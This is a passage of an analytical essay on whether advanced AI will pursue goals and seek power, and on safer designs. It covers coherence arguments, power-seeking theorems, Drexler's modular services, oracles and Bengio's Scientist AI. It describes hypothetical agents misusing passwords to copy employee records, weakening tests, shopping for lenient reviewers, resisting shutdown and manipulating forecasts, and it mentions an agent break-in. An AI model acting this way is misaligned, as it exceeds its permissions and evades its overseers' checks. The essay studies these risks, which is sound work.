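Their other experiment is a better test of worst-case reasoning. A learner repeatedly chooses between two levers. One pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, pulling the better-paying lever also sometimes loses 1,000 points. The ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a probability that it is in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian learner assigns no probability to this. Regret is the expected reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

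| Risky worlds | Learner | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian learner's worst-case reasoning protects it from a badly mistaken starting belief when most worlds are risky, though it does no better than a Bayesian who starts with the right belief. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. To choose between them, an engineer would need some idea of how likely a risky world is, but the infra-Bayesian learner is meant to work without that probability.

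## From consistent preferences to the pursuit of goals

Even if training, competition or an AI's own efforts made its preferences fully consistent, that alone would not show that the AI pursues goals, in the sense of reliably doing whatever makes some favoured outcome more likely.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. He began with systems that act in the world to achieve goals. Such a system loses some of what it values whenever its choices work against one another. It therefore has a reason to combine its goals into one utility function, maximise that function, and stop anyone from altering it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued similarly, adding that people shouldn't expect to catch a system much more capable than they are being inconsistent, because the system would have noticed the problem first.

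The argument depends mostly on the premise that the system already has goals. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected to versions of the argument that assume only that the system is intelligent.

### The twitching robot

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It doesn't seem to pursue any goal. But if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of twitches that the robot produces, and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises expected utility.

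The same trick works for any behaviour. A system's policy specifies what it would do after every possible history. Shah defines the utility of taking action a after history h as:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the robot can jerk left or right, and its policy is to go left, left, right. Over three steps it scores 3. Going left, right, right would score 2, and going right, right, left would score 0. No other sequence scores higher than the robot's own, and any other policy would likewise maximise a utility function built from it. Learning that a system maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. Money pumps don't rule out the robot's behaviour either, because it doesn't seem to want anything that an exploiter could take from it.

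The construction relies on treating whole histories as outcomes, which is the kind of fine-grained redescription that Gustafsson warned about. The axioms are more restrictive when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Judged by snapshots, they are back where they started with less money, as if they had been money-pumped. But they may just have wanted a trip to Paris, and the axioms allow preferences about trips.

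Shah similarly argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead to disaster. If a machine's utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a small mistake might be to give 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe, which would be unpleasant but hardly catastrophic. Fear of disaster makes sense for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people value about their lives, but those functions already describe goals.

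Shah answers the worry that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by asking us to imagine one containing machinery that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the robot does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But that is a fact about what people build, and the objection is only to the claim that intelligence alone implies goals in every possible system, which leaves open what the likely systems will be like. In the comments under Grace's post, Shah says that the objection, in isolation, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of whether people will build AI with goals.

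### Systems that already care about something

Grace accepts that consistency doesn't strictly imply goals, but thinks we should ask what it makes more likely. Her main reply is that a system can look consistent from the outside while being in conflict on the inside. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

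Her example of a machine is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It accepts a price of $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. We could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence of deals. But if the assistant is driven by a liking for memberships, for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

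A machine's makers may want to change it even if its preferences are consistent. Suppose a machine values red balls more on Tuesdays, which involves no contradiction. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the machine buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have paid $2 more than they needed to.

Grace expects such corrections to leave a system with roughly the aims it had before, minus the conflict. A machine that is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen might settle on valuing the red ball at twelve blue ones. It is much less likely to acquire an unrelated aim, such as riding a dolphin or twitching in a particular sequence. A corrected system also wastes less effort, just as a company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different priorities gets less done than it would under any one of them. So Grace thinks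 that pressure towards consistency usually also pushes a system towards pursuing goals.

She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will have goals, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests the pressure isn't overwhelming. But this may be weak evidence about machines, because engineers can redesign them far faster than evolution changed us.

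In the comments under her post, Grace says that a system weakly has goals if outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She argues that the first kind of system has a reason to become the second. Shah agrees that this step makes sense, though he doesn't know how strong the effect is. He says the argument is weakest at the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. He thinks it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

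Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has a deeper worry. Grace's argument depends on preferences that exist inside the machine, separately from its behaviour, but she describes such a preference as a tendency to favour some outcomes over others. That tendency is itself a fact about behaviour, so the twitching robot objection applies again.

Ngo compares expected utility to health points in video games. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, but we wouldn't learn much about human health from them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should triage patients as if each had health points would be a great advance, even without a definition of damage. Ngo agreed about triage, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, and he thinks people who reason about the design of advanced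 AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

People have conflicting desires and sometimes resolve the conflicts, even though nobody can define a desire precisely, so Ngo's worry doesn't refute Grace's argument. But her argument applies only to systems with something inside them that can conflict in the way desires do. Whether a given AI is such a system depends on how it works and can't be deduced from the axioms.

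### Simple utility functions

The utility function that fits the twitching robot is peculiar because we can write it down only by copying out what the robot does. This suggests another reply to Shah. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system has goals if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

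A program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" again and again. A program that modeled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement, and picked the movement that leads to the one approved history would be much longer and predict no better. We could predict a chess program by working through its code by hand, but for most purposes we would do better to ask what we would play if we wanted to win. Fernandez expects systems that are easiest to predict in this way to seek computing power and avoid shutdown, because that is what we would do in their place.

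Shah had already granted part of this. If a machine contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, that function must be fairly simple, and simple functions usually do produce the pursuit of goals. But Shah replies to Fernandez that the test is too broad. Many people with no technical knowledge can best predict their laptop by supposing that it wants something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world.

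The laptop example is a good objection to a test that depends on who makes the prediction. It is weaker against Fernandez's stricter version, which uses the shortest program that predicts the system, no matter who writes it. Like AIXI, that version depends on the choice of programming language, though Fernandez points out that switching languages changes the program lengths only by a fixed amount.

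The argument depends most on the premise that systems much more intelligent than us will be easiest to predict as maximisers. Fernandez believes this but defers arguing for it. The premise is also hard to check in advance. As a commenter noted, to find out whether a proposed AI behaves like a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could see directly whether it would deceive us.

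### Training on results

Training could supply the missing premise. Developers often reward an AI for how a long task turns out. A machine that trades in circles can still be maximizing a utility function over histories, but training that rewards results will give it a low score, and so will tend to produce machines that don't trade in circles. This argument doesn't need the axioms, but it covers only the systems that people are likely to train. It also assumes that a system rewarded for results comes to pursue results, and doesn't just acquire habits that happened to earn rewards.

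*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how hard it can be to tell a goal from a habit. An agent learned to open chests with keys. When its developers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. We could say that it had acquired the goal of owning keys or a habit of picking them up, and in such a simple system the two descriptions hardly differ. Thorstad doubts that language models would make this kind of mistake, since any current model can explain why it would be silly to hoard keys.

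In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result about what a system must have learned if it can carry out long tasks. The system can be given any goal from a large family. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. They assume that for every goal of depth up to n, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible.

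The proof treats the machine's choices as measurements. If a competent robot goes looking for an engineer, then repairing the machine was probably not the much better bet. Someone who sets the robot enough of these either-or goals can work out the probability P that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular result. The error in that estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

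Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The estimate's error is then limited to 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101, and less than 0.01 for depth 10,001. So a machine that reliably carries out long plans must contain, somewhere in its policy, an accurate model of how its world works.

The theorem holds no matter how the developers built the machine, and it doesn't assume that the machine satisfies the axioms of expected utility. It does assume that the world has a finite number of situations, that the machine can see everything and get from any situation to any other, and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds the machine can only partly see, and to less general machines.

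Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered how the world worked with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The long plans are essential, since Richens and colleagues prove that a machine can be perfect at goals about only the next moment without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities in its world.

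The theorem doesn't imply that anything with a good model of the world is an agent. Shah's robot could contain an excellent model and still only twitch. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive oracles, which would be essentially world models that answer questions without pursuing goals. They also stress that the theorem doesn't show that a machine uses its model to plan. The goals in the theorem come from outside the machine, and being able to pursue any goal it is given doesn't mean that a machine has a goal of its own.

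Having an accurate model does not logically imply pursuing a goal, but in practice the step from one to the other may be small. In principle, anyone with such a model can work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, given enough computing power.

### Reasons to want power

Self-protection, which Omohundro concluded AI would pursue, is an example of an instrumental goal, something worth pursuing because it helps with many other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks this conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent would pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the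 rule of law matter too. Predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

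Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V(s) is the total reward from following the best policy from s onwards, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

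Suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hall. The hall leads to three rooms, and the machine will stay forever in whichever one it picks. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of a single reward. The hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards.

Four different rewards can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a machine patient enough to ignore an occasional step of delay will stay on. Turner and colleagues prove general theorems of this kind. If one choice offers the same options as another, once the states are relabelled, plus some extra ones, most ways of reshuffling the rewards favour the choice with more options. Being off usually leaves no options, so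 most reshufflings favour staying on. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

These first theorems apply to optimal policies, and no real AI follows one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that trained systems will tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

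The argument then depends on whether a result about "most reward functions" is evidence about the aims that real machines will have. Thorstad points out that an agent maximises its own values and not a reshuffled version of them. A machine that most wants to be off will switch itself off, and the 18 other ways of assigning the rewards don't change that. A defender could reply that slightly different training might easily have given the machine one of those 18. That reply needs separate evidence about which reward functions training produces, because developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them and the theorems only describe the space of possible reward functions.

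Thorstad also shows that the same counting argument supports a harmless conclusion. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times out of four. Turner and colleagues could accept that most machines would choose Dreamland, but then we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what a machine will choose, and the prediction that it would avoid being switched off relied on counting states.

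Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* questions the further step from keeping options open to taking over. By Thorstad's account, Gallow's formal work also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But disempowering humans could close some options, for example by leaving the machine with fewer agents to deal with. Gallow adds that a tendency to keep options open is weaker than a tendency to maximize the chance that they stay open. A machine with the weaker tendency might decline to shut itself down but not do everything it could to prevent anyone from ever shutting it down.

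Thorstad is less convincing on what language models would do. A standard worry is that an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible might give everyone tumours in order to test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but it is poor evidence of how a model behaves in the middle of a long task, as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents in July 2026 made clear.

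A simpler argument about the systems people are likely to train doesn't involve counting reward functions. An AI rewarded for finishing long tasks will usually finish more of them if it is still running and has the resources it needs. Training can therefore favour instrumental goals directly, provided the system knows about the things it could acquire, has opportunities to pursue those goals, and isn't penalised by its developers for doing so. Chess programs are far better than any human player, but they don't try to take memory from other programs on the same computer, because their plans consist only of moves on a board. An AI that works across the internet for days has a much wider range of possible plans. If the world-model theorem also applies in such a messy environment, an AI that is good at many long tasks there will also have learned a lot about the people who can switch it off.

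## Tools and modular services in place of one agent

Some researchers think people could keep much more capable systems as limited as a chess program is, either by leaving every action to a person or by splitting the work among many systems with small jobs.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complains that the institute neglects the difference between a tool and an agent. His example is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does but doesn't seek to maximise anything. He grants that someone could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as Shah did for the twitching robot.

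In his definitions, which *Tools versus agents* quotes, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some other high-scoring actions, and leaves the choice to a person. Watson, IBM's system for playing the quiz show Jeopardy!, could act as an agent by speaking one answer or as a tool by listing its best candidates with a score for each.

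*Tools versus agents* considers an AI tool that someone asks to prevent human suffering. The tool finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who reads both will pick the cure, but the choice is easy only because the list is short and the bad plan is obviously bad. A real plan for ending disease might have ten thousand steps, so the person would have to rely on the tool's own summary. One commenter imagined a program that finds a way to achieve peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter, and two years later the world is peaceful because only crickets are left alive.

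Another commenter paraphrased Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky as saying that an extraordinarily powerful tool would secretly be an agent, because there is no real difference between trying to inform a user and trying to manipulate one. The commenter objected that this argument might rule out only a small fraction of the many designs Karnofsky wanted people to study.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a partial answer to the worry about manipulation, which is to score each plan a tool proposes on how things would go if the client accepted it. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if followed and plan B is worth 60, but the client has a 30% chance of following A and a 90% chance of following B. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If developers score the tool on what finally happens, A is worth 30 on average and B is worth 54, so the tool does better by offering B, and better still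 by making B sound more attractive. If they assume acceptance, A scores 100 and B scores 60, and persuasion doesn't raise either score. Drexler warns that competition could still favour harmful advice, because developers may measure success by how many people want what their system tells them.

*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. On Karnofsky's definitions, they differ only in what happens after the calculation. Anyone can remove this difference by connecting the tool's output to something that acts on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people will have good reason to do this because agents outcompete tools.

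A contributor to the forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged that both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems were useful for many more things than the tool camp expected, but to the contributor's surprise they were also extremely non-agentic. Companies have since built agents on top of such systems, but the earlier systems are still evidence that broad ability can exist without agency.

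### Drexler's service model

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls his larger proposal comprehensive AI services. He argues that AI research and development consists of tasks, such as designing training algorithms and chips and building benchmarks. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and each advance will speed up work on the rest. AI could therefore improve very quickly through the combined output of many tools, without any system rewriting itself.

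Most useful tasks are also what Drexler calls bounded, meaning that they have a limited scope, limited resources and a point at which they are finished. A translation service, for example, takes in one text and produces another. Superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology might improve its translations, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Drexler argues that training a system harder for a bounded task will usually narrow its abilities, provided that developers penalise it for using computing power and for side effects. Abilities that don't help with the task are then a waste. In the same way, a race car built to be as fast as possible can't carry a busload of passengers.

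A translation service also doesn't need to know how to build AI, because a separate service can develop it, test it and replace it with a better version. In Drexler's model, these development services make the whole collection general. He pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. When a request falls into a gap, a broader but slower service trains a new one to fill it. If that fails, a still broader and more expensive service does the necessary AI research. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he says that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

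On this account, no single system needs to be good at everything or to have long-range goals. Drexler adds that the axioms of expected utility don't change this. A system that acts only once can't show inconsistent preferences, so it satisfies the axioms trivially. Even if every service maximised some utility function, the services together might not. There is no standard way to combine their utilities, and some services have opposing jobs, such as proposing a design and finding fault with it.

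Drexler expects people to keep making the most important decisions. Armies may let AI launch defensive missiles, because a human would be too slow. But there is usually time to think about strategy, and an AI that could choose an excellent strategy could instead offer people several to choose from.

### One job done both ways

Drexler applies his model to engineering design, where separate components discuss what the client wants, turn it into a technical specification, generate designs and test them. Software work can be divided similarly. Suppose a company wants to move its 400,000-line payroll program into a new programming language.

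An organization could give one agent the whole objective of replacing an old program with a new one that does the same thing. The agent has the code, a set of passwords and a file of notes that it updates as it works. It decides what to translate first, tests its own work and continues until it judges the job done. In the second week, its tests keep failing because they need realistic salary records. It could ask an engineer for some, but it could also use its passwords to copy real employees' records, or weaken the tests. Copying the records or weakening the tests would help it finish, and nothing in the objective forbids either.

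Alternatively, the company could use four kinds of service:

- Planning: two rival services read the old code. Each has an hour to propose a way of splitting it into 800 modules of about 500 lines, and to specify what the modules pass to one another. An engineer picks one of the plans.
- Translating: a service receives one module, its specification and a style guide. It has 20 minutes to return the new code, and it keeps no memory of the job afterwards.
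- Testing: a service runs the old and new versions on the same stored inputs and lists any differences. It can't change either version.
- Reviewing: a service reads the new code and the test report, then accepts the module or rejects it with reasons.

An ordinary program passes the files along. It sends a rejected module back for another attempt, or to an engineer after three failures. Translation can therefore take at most 800 × 3 × 20 minutes, or 800 hours of computing time.

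| | One agent | Separate services |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | The agent has it for the whole job | The engineers have it, and each service has only its own task |
| Memory | Notes that the agent writes for itself | Plans, specifications and reports that engineers can read and edit |
| Authority | The agent can change anything its passwords open | Services return files, and engineers choose the plan and install the result |
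| Stopping point | When the agent judges that the job is done | When a service delivers its output or uses up its budget |

A code-translation service that lacks realistic salary records has no way to get them. It returns poor code, and an engineer has to take over the module. The company has a safer system, but its engineers have more work.

### What the division costs

Suppose the old program has an undocumented rule for rounding half a cent. The single agent might discover the rule in the twelfth module and apply it to all the others. The translating service would keep making the same mistake until someone added the rule to the style guide. Modules can also pass their own tests but fail when combined, for example if one writes the day first in dates and another reads the month first. Someone would have to write a test for the whole program and decide which module to change.

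Drexler acknowledges the criticism that his approach could have high development costs. He replies that it looks expensive only to people who imagine cutting a unified system into pieces. Engineers usually combine existing parts instead, such as the vision and planning components of a self-driving car. He also argues that a single agent would have to carry out the same subtasks internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

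Drexler cites a 2017 translation system as evidence that specialisation helps. The system sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. But the experts learned their specialities while training together inside one system, so the result doesn't show that services built separately, with fixed inputs and outputs, would work as well.

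He proposes making up for the loss of learning by pooling experience centrally. A self-driving car can learn from other cars' mistakes as well as its own, because its developers can train the next version on millions of miles of driving a day from the whole fleet. In the payroll case, a development service could study each day's rejected modules and produce a better translator overnight. That would recover the rounding rule, though later than the single agent would have found it.

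*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. In his review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admits that language models are very different from anything he had anticipated, but he thinks his abstract model still fits well.

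Foundation models make the services cheaper to build but less independent of one another. All four payroll services could use the same language model with different instructions, and they would be able to handle both programming languages from the start. But a reviewer with the same training as the translator may overlook the same mistakes. The company would do better to use a different model for reviewing, if it could find a good enough one.

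Drexler thinks the industry has been moving toward the kind of modular services he described. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he points to the growing number of products in which one model directs several specialised ones, and argues that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT's release, that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services instead of one independent agent.

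### When the parts add up to an agent

A model that directs other models could also bring back the problem. Suppose the payroll company finds that its engineers are slowing the project down. It puts a language model in place of the program that passes the files along, tells this coordinator to finish by June, and lets it revise the plan and extend the budgets. The four services haven't changed, but the assembled system now has a goal, a memory and ways to pursue it. If the reviewer keeps rejecting a module, the coordinator can get closer to finishing by finding a more lenient reviewer.

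This could happen even without a coordinator. If the company tried many arrangements of services and kept whichever finished the most modules, it might end up with one that was good at getting bad code past the reviewer, though nobody had designed it to. Drexler accepted in 2019 that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He said that there is no clear line between agents and non-agents, and that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour needed further study.

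Drexler gives a fuller answer in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), an essay he produced by steering and editing drafts from the AI model Claude. He proposes organising AI work the way institutions handle large projects. Competing AI planners suggest options, and people choose among them with advice from AI critics. Specialised systems then carry out tasks with fixed budgets while others monitor the results, and people revise the plan. He argues that resistance to correction isn't a problem when the plan includes ways to change it.

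He argues that collusion would require the components to cooperate towards some improper goal, and that a sensible design hinders this by giving them opposed roles, different training and limited ways to communicate. He agrees that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself. But he thinks that whether a system has such a goal depends on how people design it and its tasks, not on how capable it is.

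Drexler's comparison with institutions only partly supports his case. He observes that spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands the whole project, but the space agency as a whole did have that goal and needed a great deal of money to achieve it. The philosopher Christian List argues that companies and nations can be agents in their own right, partly because social scientists successfully predict their behaviour by treating them as agents. Giving every employee a bounded job doesn't prevent this. If List is right, Drexler's design is safe mainly because people choose the goals and can change them, and it becomes less safe as they hand those decisions over.

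Keeping the components separate may also be difficult. In the Hugging Face break-in, a goal spread from one AI agent to hundreds of others. Drexler could fairly reply that running many agents at once is very different from giving them opposed roles and restricting what they can send one another. Engineers would have to test whether those restrictions would hold against very capable systems.

### From a design to a working system

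Drexler has described a coherent alternative to a single agent with long-range goals, which is enough to refute the claim that broad ability logically requires such an agent. His description doesn't show whether the alternative could compete. One reader objected that someone who simply wants more money would find it enormously valuable to have an agent that earns as much as possible with almost no supervision, and that services don't offer this. Drexler says that money-maximising agents present particularly difficult problems. Even a sympathetic guide to his work, *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, finds that he hasn't said enough about when people might still want agents.

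A design also can't ensure its users will stick to it. The payroll company could let its coordinator install new code by changing a single permission, and it might well do so the first time a deadline is close and the engineers are busy. In 2019 Drexler thought people would probably build general-purpose agents eventually unless somebody actively prevented it. He hoped that by then AI services would be good enough to help control them.

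## Predictors that answer questions without acting

Another way to limit an AI is to let it only answer questions, and researchers call such a system an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined several ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

But answers affect the world too. An oracle that already had goals could use its answers to persuade people to give it more control. Bostrom has suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers, which would make it harder for one of them to lie. However, an oracle can also acquire an interest in what happens in the world even when its makers want only accuracy from it.

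### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month, and its depositors trust an oracle's forecasts. If the oracle announces 5%, the chance stays at 5%. If it announces 60%, enough depositors withdraw their money to make failure 60% likely. If it announces 99%, the resulting panic makes failure 99% likely. All three forecasts are correct once people have heard them.

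Forecasters often measure accuracy by squared error, the square of the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for survival. For the 60% forecast, the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

| Announced chance of failure | Chance of failure after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
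| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts therefore does best by announcing 99%. This is true even if it has no goal of harming the bank, because a doomed bank's fate is easier to predict than a shaky one's. Comparing several oracles wouldn't expose the problem if developers had rewarded them all the same way.

A lot depends on the training method. If developers try many versions of the oracle and keep the ones with the lowest error, they will tend to keep versions that announce 99%. A method that only nudges each forecast towards what happened needn't have this effect. If the oracle announces 60%, the bank fails 60% of the time, so the upward and downward nudges cancel out and the forecast stays there.

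### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks developers can build a predictor with no such stake. In February 2025, he and his co-authors proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he says people can get the benefits of AI without agents.

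In this design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the world model produces two theories of how a drug works. The first is 70% likely to be right and implies a 90% chance that the drug will help a certain patient. The second is 30% likely to be right and implies a 20% chance. The inference machine should then output a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

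Bengio and his co-authors propose that scientists use the system to speed up their research, developers use it as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents, and AI researchers use it to help build more intelligent systems safely. They argue that predictions are enough to design experiments. For example, scientists could ask which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and then run it themselves.

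To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, they also suggest asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. For the bank, the answer is 5%. This works less well once people depend on the system. If depositors already check its forecasts every morning, a forecast for a world without the system describes depositors who behave differently from the real ones.

### Claims and facts

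Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to prevent implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and that may not show in a system's answers. They see two sources of it in current training. Language models learn to imitate text written by people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of.

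Their first remedy is to change the training data. A program would turn every source into two kinds of records. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would be recorded as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a report that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record would state only that the society made this claim, and the predictor could still give the claim a negligible probability.

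Suppose the data include a newspaper article that calls our bank sound. Before reading it, the predictor gives a 90% probability to the bank's being sound. The newspaper had an 80% chance of printing the article if the bank is sound, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the bank buys a lot of advertising. The probability that the bank is sound is now:

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.72 / 0.78 = 92%

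So the article is only weak evidence. A system trained to imitate newspapers would simply say that the bank is sound.

Most facts of this kind never appear in the data as facts, so the predictor needs another way to learn about them. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer has to include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain hundreds of reports by different chemists, while a theory that ignored it would have to explain each report separately.

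Bengio and colleagues therefore expect training to favour facts over imitation, but they describe this as an assumption to be tested. It seems more likely to hold in chemistry than in politics, where people often repeat a claim because their friends believe it. They also don't promise that the predictor would discover moral truths. It could learn that someone called torture wrong without settling whether moral claims can be true.

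### Training without a stake in the outcome

The predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what a set of initial beliefs becomes after updating on all the data:

Target probability of y, given x = P₀(y, given x and D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, P₀ is the initial beliefs, which favour simpler explanations of how the world works, and D is a set of records. Once P₀ and D are fixed, each question has one target answer, whatever anyone would like to happen. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims at this answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor or its computing power is too limited.

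The second remedy is consequence-invariance, the property that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Developers can't score the predictor on what happens after they release its forecasts, or use those results to choose between saved versions of it. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. If asked how likely the bank is to fail when the system announces 60%, it should say 60%, and for an announcement of 99% it should say 99%. Both answers are correct and earn the same score, so the incentive to ruin the bank is gone.

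Forecasts of 5%, 60% and 99% would all come true. In this design, a scaffold chooses which one to release. The scaffold is ordinary code around the predictor that people can read and audit. It might choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 5%. If no forecast would come true, for instance because depositors always did the opposite of what they expected others to do, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

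At the end of the month, developers may add the bank's fate to the next predictor's training data as an ordinary record. But the old incentive could return through the market. Suppose one company sells a predictor that announced 99% and another sells one that announced 5%. Customers who compare track records will prefer the first, and other developers may copy it. To prevent this, consequence-invariance would have to cover how people choose predictors as well as how they train them.

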